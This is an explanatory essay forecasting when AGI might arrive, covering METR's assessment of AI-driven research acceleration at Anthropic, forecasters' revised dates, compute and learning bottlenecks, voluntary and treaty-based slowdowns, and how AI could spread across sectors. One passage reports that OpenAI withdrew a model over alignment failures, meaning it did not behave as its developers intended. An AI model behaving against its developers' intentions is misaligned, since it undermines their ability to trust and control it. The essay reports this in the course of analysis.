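Claude "leads" when it completes the work with only high-level human supervision, which is one level below full autonomy on Anthropic's six-level scale. For over 90% of the work, Claude does at least large parts of the job under close direction.

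None of these figures shows how much faster research has become, because AI may write longer programs than people do, or programs that matter less. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate the effect on research from one of them. Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He calculates that if each line is as good and as concise as before, coding agents alone have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree. *My picture of the present in AI* gives a lower estimate, from before the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview, that AI was speeding up engineering work at OpenAI and Anthropic by about 1.6 times, up from 1.4 at the start of 2026.

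Pistillo and colleagues find that decision-making is the least automated part of AI research. People still set the research directions and decide whether to start an expensive training run or release a model. This already slows the work, since Anthropic reports that its Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input. Companies therefore have a strong reason to hand more decisions to AI. In one recent Anthropic project, AI agents designed every experiment, and the only meaningful human contribution was to set the direction.

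### METR's investigation at Anthropic

The best evidence on whether this work has sped up AI progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

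The main measurement was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The result relies partly on unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October 2026.

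Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses of the same data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR got only 1.4 when it included models from all developers. It suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the measured acceleration comes from that error.

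METR's main conclusion, a judgement based on this measurement and other evidence, is that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 or 3 times. METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks other factors besides AI probably played a large part in late 2025.

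Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures. In informal polls, users of its most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into their answers. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and its framing. If the company is progressing only twice as fast, either the employees greatly overestimate their gains or something other than their time is holding research back.

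The public cannot check most of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said revealing what drives the speed-up would help others go faster too. METR admits that readers have to rely on its judgement more than they should on a question this important.

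*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. The public version said that AI was speeding up the company's research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low. The public version was more cautious even though Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and news of rapid progress might attract investors. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration. The public version is therefore weak evidence against a doubling.

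A lasting speed-up of this size would make a large difference to a forecast of AGI in the 2030s. Suppose a forecaster expects AGI at the end of 2040, 14 years after the end of 2026, assuming that AI improves at its historical pace. If progress stays twice as fast, the 14 years become seven and AGI arrives at the end of 2033. At 1.4 times the historical pace it arrives at the end of 2036, and at three times in the second half of 2031. This calculation assumes that the speed-up applies to everything AGI requires and stays constant. Forecasters who had already allowed for faster progress would need to move their dates by less.

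### The AI Futures Project's November update

On 10 November Lifland and colleagues used METR's report to revise their dates for a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which could replace a company's human researchers. They first estimated how much of the faster pace AI had caused, and got a speed-up of 1.7 times. Simple arithmetic with METR's figures gives much the same result:

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

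METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 would give anything from 1.24 to 2.6, even if the 80% is right.

Increasing the pace of progress 1.7-fold is much harder than increasing employees' productivity 1.7-fold, because progress also depends on computing power, which doesn't grow just because programmers work faster. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this pace is five months ahead of their *AI 2027* scenario.

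They then dated SAR in several ways:

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report, assuming exponential growth | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the shares of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing research speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
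| Tom Davidson's simplified model, if software progress alone can sustain an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| The AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The first three methods do not account for further automation speeding up the research, so they could give dates that are too late. The second relies on employees' own reports, which could make its date too early. Several of the six methods use data from Anthropic, and a mistake in METR's estimate would affect more than one of them, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

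Taking everything into account, all the forecasters now think SAR will probably arrive in 2027. Lifland's previous median was around 2030, and Kokotajlo had given SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also give Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which could automate all white-collar work, a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Both current forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, although Lifland and colleagues want the industry to pause.

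Zvi Mowshowitz, an AI commentator who publishes as thezvi, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. If nobody slowed AI down, he would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to SAR existed by the end of 2028. He worries that some people now expect superintelligence in 2027, which he considers only a serious possibility.

He also thinks many forecasters were surprised because they had not taken the companies' earlier statements seriously. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* recounts that Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times about six weeks before METR's report, while Ryan Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. On this view, forecasters who had been following the companies closely should change their forecasts less in response to METR's findings. The findings still matter because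 METR, unlike Anthropic, is independent.

### Reasons the speed-up could be smaller or fade

AI progress can speed up for a while without AI contributing to the research, for example when people invent a new training method. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. But companies were already releasing reasoning models in 2024, so their introduction does not easily explain a further acceleration after October 2025.

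Mowshowitz accepts that the publicly available models could be read as showing one jump, at Mythos, and no lasting change in the rate of progress. The case for continuing acceleration therefore depends heavily on models that only Anthropic and a few outsiders have examined. Naam also found that the reliability of OpenAI's agents on real research tasks grew slowly between June and October 2026. This finding concerns a different company and measures something else, so it doesn't contradict METR's estimate, but it is hard to reconcile with a speed-up that already affects all kinds of work.

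Anthropic's index mostly measures tasks whose results are easy to check, and Infobae reports that METR thinks this could exaggerate the real improvement. The rate of improvement between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually low, which would make the recent rate look higher by comparison. METR could instead have underestimated the improvement if further automation is already adding to the pace. AI still cannot do some of the research. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

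If AI tools doubled the pace of research and then stopped speeding it up, forecast dates would move closer, but progress would settle at the new rate instead of accelerating into an explosion. In July 2026 Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham of METR presented a paper, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, that models whether the feedback from AI improving AI research could be strong enough to sustain itself. Chan and colleagues wrote in September that the gains from automating research had not reached the level needed for an explosion, but that newer systems were probably approaching it.

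Computing power may prevent AI from reaching that level, or slow it down afterwards. Researchers need computers to test their ideas, so if a company had ten times as many AI researchers and the same computers, each could run only a tenth as many experiments. Choosing better experiments could partly make up for this, which is why the AI Futures Project emphasizes research taste. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. But researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small tests, and AI might find better ways to do this.

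Experiments also take time. A training run can last three months or more, so a company that had to finish one run before starting the next could produce at most four generations of models a year, however quickly its AI had ideas. Companies can avoid some of this delay by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained, or by training more efficiently, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go. Training data could become scarce too, since Chan and colleagues expect internet text to grow too slowly to support even the present pace after 2028. AI can generate some of its own training data, but this may work less well in fields where answers can't be checked.

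METR looked for limits on algorithms, computing power and data at Anthropic and saw no evidence of a significant one in the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this finding because its view of the possible limits changed several times as Anthropic provided more detail. Mowshowitz says that Anthropic redacted the analysis of these limits, so outsiders cannot judge whether they are distant or just hard to see.

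### From AI research to every other job

AI research may be one of the easier kinds of skilled work to automate. It happens mostly on computers, and many of its results are measurable. AI companies also have more data about it than about other kinds of work, and more to gain from automating it. But an AI that was better than any human at designing training methods might still be poor at running a school or settling a legal dispute, and it could not repair a roof because it would have no body.

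It could, however, help build systems that do those things. Mowshowitz expects SAR to lead quickly to TED-AI for this reason, and the AI Futures Project's high odds for TED-AI before 2028 imply a similar view. The speed depends partly on what AI must learn for the other jobs. An AI that changes a training program can run it, see whether the result improved and try again. Chan and colleagues point out that in biology, an AI may have to wait for experiments that are slower, more expensive and harder to interpret. Thousands of extra AI researchers could design better experiments, but the cells would still take as long to grow. Chan and colleagues therefore think AI could become superhuman in fields such as mathematics and hacking long before it is superhuman in general.

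How much automated AI research would bring a forecast forward depends on the definition of AGI. TED-AI would nearly meet LEAP's standard once a company sold it at an acceptable cost, but high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would also require affordable robots. If SAR arrived at the end of 2027 and the remaining problems took another three to ten years, HLMI would arrive between the end of 2030 and the end of 2037. Someone could therefore accept the AI Futures Project's date for automated research and still not expect machines to match people at every task until the 2030s.

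## What could delay AGI into the 2030s or beyond?

Even if AI companies soon automate much of their own research, AGI could still arrive later than the earliest forecasts. Today's systems may lack essential abilities that more of the same training won't give them, though recent results have weakened the case for this without settling it. Companies could also run short of chips, power or money, but chips and power probably won't hold progress back much before 2030. Finally, companies and governments could decide to slow down. Deliberate slowdowns have so far caused delays of weeks or months, although an agreement between governments could add years.

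### Learning on the job

In an April 2026 interview, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said researchers still had to solve problems with continuous learning, memory, reasoning and consistency before AGI, according to Tom's Guide. AI models don't update their knowledge when given new information, and they lose track of details in long conversations. They can solve difficult mathematics problems and then make a basic logical mistake. Hassabis evidently doesn't expect these problems to last long, since six months later he forecast AGI in two to three years.

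Continuous learning, which researchers usually call continual learning, has attracted the most debate. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains why it is hard. A model stores its knowledge in its weights, the numbers that control how strongly each artificial neuron influences others. Training adjusts the weights, and the company then freezes them before customers use the model. Later training on something new can overwrite what the model already knew. Researchers call this "catastrophic forgetting" and have known about it for more than 35 years. The human brain largely avoids it by storing new memories quickly in one region, the hippocampus, while another, the neocortex, changes slowly.

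AI companies get around the problem with the context window, the text that a model can refer to while it works. A new employee may need six months to become useful. If a model could keep six months of notes and conversations in its context window, it might not need to change its weights. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes this approach in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), but he doubts that it will work. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told him that a model trained on short contexts may do worse on long ones. Patel takes this as a hint that skill at short tasks doesn't automatically carry over to long ones, though he admits he may be reading too much into the remark. Anything a model learns in its context window also disappears unless the company can get it into the weights. Patel estimates that 30–50% of an AI company's computing power goes to serving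 customers, and almost none of that work improves the model.

Anthropic's staff have been more optimistic. Transformer reports that in August 2025 Amodei said there was some evidence that continual learning "is not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that a satisfying solution would come in 2026. But continual learning was still on Hassabis's list in April 2026, and Patel still considered it unsolved that June.

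### Skills that companies cannot rehearse

Patel also argues that AI will struggle to learn many skills because companies have no way to let it practise them. He says a task must be both easy to check and "grindable", meaning that thousands of copies of the model can attempt it from the same starting point. Coding is grindable because a company can copy a software project a thousand times. When a model shops online, it is easy to check whether the right item arrived, but Amazon would detect and block a thousand automated shoppers. Patel suggests that this is one reason models have improved more slowly at using ordinary websites and applications than at coding.

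Patel expects AI's weakness at using websites to disappear, because companies can build imitation websites for practice, and AI that is good at coding could build them more cheaply. He is more doubtful that AI will learn to win court cases, run election campaigns or build businesses. Each attempt takes months or years, and nobody can replay an election a thousand times to find out which decision won it. People learn such skills from few examples, but Patel estimates that models learn from examples during training about a millionth as efficiently as people do, so they would need far more attempts than the world can supply.

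The companies answer that training on enough different tasks will produce a general ability to plan, recover from mistakes and learn within a session. If so, a model wouldn't need to practise elections to run one. Patel calls this an open empirical question, and it is the two sides' main disagreement.

### Making it reliable, and understanding the physical world

When Andrej Karpathy was asked in October 2025 what the bottlenecks were, he replied "Actually making it work", as quoted by FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting group. A product has to work reliably, not just once in a demonstration. Naam calculated short 80% time horizons from real work at Google and OpenAI, which suggests that reliability was still a problem a year later.

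Karpathy's opinion of coding agents changed quickly, however. Twyman reports in *Daily AI Report from D.C* that Karpathy tried new ones that December and wrote that his profession was being "dramatically refactored". His comment was about programming and gave no new date for AGI, but it came only two months after he had placed AGI a decade away.

Yann LeCun's objection is more fundamental. He left Meta to build "world models", systems meant to learn how the physical world behaves, at a startup called AMI, and considers large language models a dead end, as Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports. Kiến Thức's *Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh* gives the figures behind his favourite comparison. A large language model may train on 20 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, of about three bytes each. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and receives about two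 megabytes of visual data per second:

Model: 20 trillion × 3 bytes = 60 terabytes

Child: 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes = 115 terabytes

LeCun concludes that text alone leaves out most of what a child learns about space, objects and cause and effect. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because bytes measure storage, not useful information. What a child sees changes little from one second to the next. Children born blind receive almost none of this data and still develop general intelligence. LeCun may well be right that robots need to learn from physical experience, which would delay high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The argument is less relevant to AGI as LEAP defines it, because that definition does not require physical work.

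### What the fallen benchmarks show

In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Some of them may still have expected AGI soon, because a person can think it requires another invention and expect that invention within a year. Even AGI built in 2030 might not prove them wrong, because companies keep adding new training methods to the approaches that were current in 2025.

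Since then, AI has done things that many sceptics did not expect so soon. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 without OpenAI's memory features. In November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The original proof was 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets software check every step, and Anthropic used Claude to cut it to 76,000. The hypothesis is one of the Millennium Prize Problems, and a quarter of LEAP's experts had given AI only a 30% chance of solving any of them by 2040.

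These results are strong evidence against the claim that language models can only repeat what people have already written. They are much weaker evidence against Patel's argument, because he expects AI to master tasks like proofs and games. Software can check a proof, and a model can replay a game any number of times. A better test would be a skill with slow, unrepeatable feedback, such as managing a company for a year. No benchmark yet measures such a skill convincingly, partly because the test would also be slow and impossible to repeat.

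Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) finds that METR's November report on faster progress at Anthropic partly changed the minds of some observers who had been more sceptical. Patel moved towards earlier dates that month, while LeCun shows no sign of doing so. The article also quotes a sceptic of intelligence explosions who complained that the redacted report "is missing too much" to be convincing.

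In Wave 8 of LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040, but its summary of the results doesn't include their answers. The panel's forecast dates show only that the typical expert expects something to delay AGI.

Nobody knows how long it would take to find a missing method, but a hypothetical case gives a sense of scale. Suppose AGI needs one new idea, and each year of research at the 2025 pace has a 10% chance of producing it. Counting from the end of 2026, the median wait is about six and a half years, until mid-2033. If AI permanently doubles the pace of research, the median wait falls to just over three years, until spring 2030. A missing ability therefore doesn't have to delay AGI for long, but it makes the date much less predictable.

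### Why computing power could make 2030 a turning point

Some forecasters think AGI will probably come by about 2030 or else much later. They reason that AI has improved mainly because companies used more computing power, or compute, to train it. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. Better chips account for some of that growth, but most of it comes from buying more chips, and no company can keep multiplying its spending without running out of money, electricity or chips to buy. Progress should then slow, and if AGI hasn't arrived by then, the remaining improvement could take decades.

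Several estimates place the limits on the growth of AI training around the end of the decade. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* projects that the largest training runs in 2030 will need 4–16 gigawatts, enough to power millions of American homes. Companies' current efforts can probably supply about 10 gigawatts, so the report doesn't expect energy to stop growth before 2030. It reaches a similar conclusion about chips, since a single company can already hold 10–40% of the world's data-center AI chips. By 2030, a developer could train a model with 100,000 times the compute of GPT-4, the leading language model of 2023, which means growth of just over fivefold a year. The report considers investment the main unknown.

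*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimated that the largest training runs could grow by roughly another 10,000 times before they reached power and other limits. If they grow fivefold a year, that will take 5.7 years from mid-2025, or until early 2031.

The following numbers are only an illustration. Assume that every tenfold increase in compute brings a 10% chance of AGI, if AGI has not arrived already. Then

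P(AGI within n years) = 1 − 0.9^(n × log₁₀ g)

where g is the yearly growth in compute. Ten years of fivefold growth contain almost exactly seven tenfold increases, which give a 52% chance of AGI. Ten years of 1.5-fold growth contain only 1.8, for a chance of 17%.

If compute grows fivefold a year from 2027 to 2030 and 1.5-fold a year after that, the chance of AGI reaches 26% by the end of 2030 but only 38% by the end of 2040. If AGI hasn't already arrived, it has a 7% chance of arriving in each fast year and a less than 2% chance in each slow year. Under these assumptions, AGI is much more likely to arrive from 2027 to 2030 than in any four years of the 2030s, but it will probably come after 2040.

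### What better algorithms do to the argument

Better algorithms achieve the same result with less compute, so progress could continue after spending stops growing. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about 3.5-fold a year. The 10% chance in the table applies to each tenfold increase in effective compute.

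| Growth in compute per year | Growth in algorithmic efficiency per year | Chance of AGI within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | None | 52% |
| 1.5-fold | None | 17% |
| 5-fold | 3.5-fold | 73% |
| 1.5-fold | 3.5-fold | 53% |
| 1.5-fold | 1.4-fold | 28% |

A sharp slowdown in compute reduces the chance from 73% to 53% if algorithms keep improving at the old rate, and to 28% if their improvement slows in proportion to compute, as in the last row. The case for "by 2030 or much later" therefore depends heavily on whether researchers can keep finding better algorithms without more and more computers to test them on.

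Whitfill and his co-authors assume that they can't. In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithmic progress depends on the compute available for experiments. Because both compute and the time horizon grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, it follows that

growth rate of time horizon = constant × growth rate of compute

Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of AI's time horizon. Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's 2025 projection of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI would then reach 50% reliability on month-long software tasks in 2033, four years later than if the old trend continued. For 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years.

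The delay is longer at higher success rates because AI has to make more of that progress after the slowdown begins. The same thing happens with METR's more recent figures. If the time horizon doubles every four months while compute grows fivefold a year, 1.5-fold growth would lengthen the doubling time to

4 × ln 5 ÷ ln 1.5 = 16 months

If this change happened at the start of 2030, AI would already be able to complete software tasks that take a person a working year at 50% and 80% success, so those dates would stay the same. The rough date for 99% success would move from spring 2031 to early 2035.

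The evidence for a strict link between compute and the time horizon is mixed. Whitfill and colleagues tested part of their model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each of which uses the same training methods for models of different sizes. The horizon rose fairly steadily with compute but levelled off somewhat among the largest models, and the researchers do not consider this result decisive. Their model also rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI researchers improve software fast enough to drive progress without much more compute.

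METR's findings at Anthropic seem to contradict the model, because METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. But Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. Both findings could be right if Anthropic spent more on experiments, which METR's statement about training compute doesn't cover. If Imas and Garicano are right, the acceleration would fade when spending stops rising.

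METR's original time-horizon paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, forecast that limits on compute would slow the growth of time horizons somewhat, with more investment in algorithms making up part of the loss. It also forecast that AI would automate a substantial part of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours. Recent models appear to have reached that length.

AI could still progress a great deal before any slowdown. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds up the growth still possible in training compute, algorithmic efficiency and the computing power used to run AI. If progress continues only until scaling reaches its limits, total AI research effort could still grow a hundred-billion-fold over a decade. Nobody knows how much AGI requires, so this may or may not be enough.

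Funding could run out before power or chips do. Investors pay for data centers years before the revenue arrives, so a loss of confidence could stop construction quickly. *AI #196* mentions a stock market fall in November 2026 large enough for President Trump to intervene. One fall doesn't show that companies will cut their budgets, but a prolonged decline could bring the slowdown forward from 2030.

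### How much companies have slowed down so far

In 2026 the leading AI companies began to delay some of their work for safety reasons. OpenAI withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra before its release because of what Mowshowitz's *AI #188* calls alignment failures, meaning the model did not behave as its developers intended. The gap was short, since OpenAI offered a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol, at about the same time and had released GPT-6.2 Astra by late November.

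Amodei called for a wider slowdown in September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators in each company, then setting limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and finally coordinating with other governments. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he hoped to gain "even an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of ability. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that companies need to pace development.

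On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which is hostile to the plan, adds that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new model that advances the frontier for research on later models, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

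A rule like that could matter more than a single delay of six weeks. If each training run takes three months and depends on the model before it, a 14-day wait cuts the maximum from four generations a year to about 3.5, and a wait of 60 to 90 days cuts it to between 2.4 and 2. The effect on progress would be smaller, because older models could continue the research during the wait.

Voluntary delays are also hard to sustain while competitors continue. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also by Mowshowitz, objects that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race by racing itself.

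### What governments have done

Governments have so far done little to slow AI down. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown in September because "whoever wins AI wins". China responded by calling Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook". The White House later signed a "morally binding" safety accord with the technology companies. *AI #188* describes the accord as permission for the companies to meet and agree on safety standards. Such an agreement could slow them down, but the accord doesn't set a pace for AI development.

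Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further and have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Amodei opposes a full pause, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first. The ban might not delay AGI even if it passed, because a system could match human professionals without being superintelligent.

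### Why forecasts leave out deliberate slowdown

Forecasting models extend past trends in quantities such as compute, time horizons and research speed, but a treaty or a ban has no past trend to extend. Many forecasters also want to show what will happen if nobody acts, so that people can decide whether to act, and such a warning may prevent the event it predicts. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Their 2027 date for a Superhuman AI Researcher assumes no such slowdown, so missing that date because governments took their advice would not make the forecast wrong.

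A slowdown would not have to be very long to move an early forecast into the 2030s. Suppose AGI would arrive at the end of 2028 without a slowdown. Amodei's extra year or two would move it to the end of 2029 or 2030. If companies instead worked at half speed from the start of 2027, the remaining two years of work would take four, and AGI would arrive at the end of 2030. Anthropic's six weeks would make almost no difference.

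A complete pause may achieve less than its length suggests, because companies could keep installing computers while it lasts. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a period of rapid progress that starts with an Automated Coder and ends with Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). At full speed it takes 18 months. Research capacity doubles every year, even during a pause, so the amount of research a company can do between years a and b is proportional to 2^b − 2^a. If the company pauses for the first year, it finishes at the time T when

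2^T − 2^1 = 2^1.5 − 2^0

T is 1.94 years, or about 23 months, so a 12-month pause delays TED-AI by only five months. A longer delay would require either a longer pause or a limit on computers in addition to the pause.

The AI Futures Project has proposed an agreement, called Plan A, that would last much longer. As Gan summarises it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They pause development in 2035, when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Each country declares its computing power, and inspectors count chips and audit data centers. Under this plan, AI that meets many definitions of AGI would arrive in the mid-2030s, though the AI Futures Project's forecasters think such AI could arrive before 2028.

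Gan asks how long such a pause could hold. In his example, one country is six months behind and copies much of its progress from the leader. Copying becomes less useful as the gap narrows, so the country would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. But both countries' computing power keeps growing during the pause, and after two years a secret program would need less than six months to catch up. The other country then has less time to respond, so the inspections needed to deter cheating become more expensive, and eventually they cost more than the agreement is worth.

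| Terms of the pause | How long both countries still gain from keeping it |
|---|---|
| Gan's main example | 18.9 months |
| Both countries also do verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Not at all |

All of these are far shorter than Plan A's five years. The exact figures depend on payoffs Gan assumed, and he presents them as illustrations. His mechanism is more convincing than his numbers, and it suggests that a pause meant to last through the late 2030s would need cheap inspections and probably a limit on new chips. If the agreement collapsed before 2040, both countries would resume with far more computing power than when they stopped.

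## What would full integration into every sector require?

Shortages or international agreements could delay AGI. But even if it arrived tomorrow, it would take time to reach every sector. AGI could change software and office work almost at once, but hospitals, factories and building sites would also need robots, new equipment, access to data and changes in the law. Until they had these, the tasks AGI couldn't do would limit how much they benefited from it.

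### Five levels of integration

"Integrated into every sector" can mean anything from a chatbot on every desk to a world without jobs, so a forecast has to specify a level of integration and a measurable quantity to track it.

| Level | What it means | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Workers can use AGI if they want to | Share of firms or workers with access |
| Use for single tasks | People use it for parts of their jobs, which otherwise stay the same | Share of work hours in which AGI assists |
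| Redesigned processes | Employers rearrange jobs, equipment and supply chains around it | Share of a sector's output that comes from redesigned processes |
| Unsupervised operation | AGI completes whole tasks, and people only set goals and accept results | Share of task time with no human step |
| Automation of whole occupations | Machines do everything the occupation involves | Share of former jobs in occupations that no longer need people |

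Full integration requires redesigned processes in every sector. It doesn't require the automation of whole occupations, although that is what many people picture.

The measured level of integration depends heavily on the measure chosen. Suppose all 100 employees of a company have access to AGI and each uses it for two hours of a 40-hour week. The company scores 100% on access, 5% on work hours and possibly zero on every other measure. LEAP has used work hours. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), its experts expect generative AI to assist with 18% of work hours in 2030, up from about 4% in November 2024. Even if they are right, employers may have reorganised little by then.

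AGI could also enter a sector through its products. A carmaker could use AGI to design cars and run the factory, or build AGI into the cars. A bakery could use AGI to order flour but would gain nothing by putting it in bread, so "all products" can only mean those that would benefit. The natural measure of integration into products is the share in use that contain AGI, which changes slowly when products last a long time. If every new tractor contained AGI from the start of 2035 and tractors lasted 15 years, half of those in use would have it by mid-2042.

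### How much work can people hand over?

In *The Delegation Divide*, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026) estimated how much of the world's work people could hand over to the AI agents publicly available in October 2026. They used two Anthropic models to rate 18,796 task descriptions from a US database of occupations, then weighted the results by employment in 146 countries. The ratings cover only what was technically feasible for an agent with software tools and no body.

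Agents can do at least substantial steps by themselves in tasks that make up 35.2% of working time. They can do the whole task, to the standard of a competent worker, for only 2.5% of working time. The 35.2% counts all the time a task takes, even if a person still has to do some of it. Counting only the part an agent could take over gives 29.5%.

| Occupation group | At least partly delegable | Most common barrier to full delegation |
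|---|---|---|
| Managers | 81.8% | Access to systems, data or places |
| Clerical support workers | 78.3% | Access |
| Professionals | 69.9% | Access |
| Technicians | 64.4% | Access |
| Service and sales workers | 39.6% | Physical work |
| Machine operators | 18.4% | Physical work |
| Skilled agricultural workers | 17.4% | Physical work |
| Craft and related trades | 17.4% | Physical work |
| Elementary occupations, such as labouring | 12.3% | Physical work |

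The results depend heavily on which model does the rating. One model's ratings gave 35.3% and the other's gave 51.4%. The published figure is close to the lower one because the researchers used the lower rating whenever the two differed. People who rated 300 of the tasks without seeing the models' answers matched the models' combined rating exactly on 71% of them, but one of the researchers led that group.

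Agents were most likely to be able to finish a task alone if it would take a person about 12 minutes, although the models estimated those times too. METR's time horizons of many hours are for self-contained tasks, whereas a long task in an ordinary job usually includes a decision, a meeting or a signature, and one such step is enough to rule out full delegation. Even in the most delegable occupation overall, clerks who code and proofread documents, agents could fully take over only 67.7% of the work.

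AGI would be more capable than these agents, so it would overcome some of the limits, but greater ability alone wouldn't remove the legal ones. Licensing, liability or a required signature is a barrier to fully delegating 44.8% of professionals' work, and a need for personal trust is a barrier for 50.2%. These shares overlap because a task can face several barriers.

*Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) simulated workers using a chatbot and estimated that it could save substantial time on at least half of the tasks in 46.6% of US occupations. Apart from limits inherent in a chatbot, such as its inability to do physical work, the main obstacles were privacy rules and proprietary systems that the chatbot couldn't use. Many employers could therefore get more from the AI they already have by changing which data and systems it can access.

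### Four sectors

**Software** could reach the higher levels first, because the work and the product are both digital. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño estimate that agents can already do substantial parts of every task of a database designer or administrator, but can complete only 6.4% of the work alone. AGI could raise that figure quickly if companies gave it passwords, customer data and permission to change live systems. For it to work unsupervised, someone would also have to take responsibility for a failure that shut down a bank. Automating the whole occupation would not require robots, though people might still want to decide what software to build.

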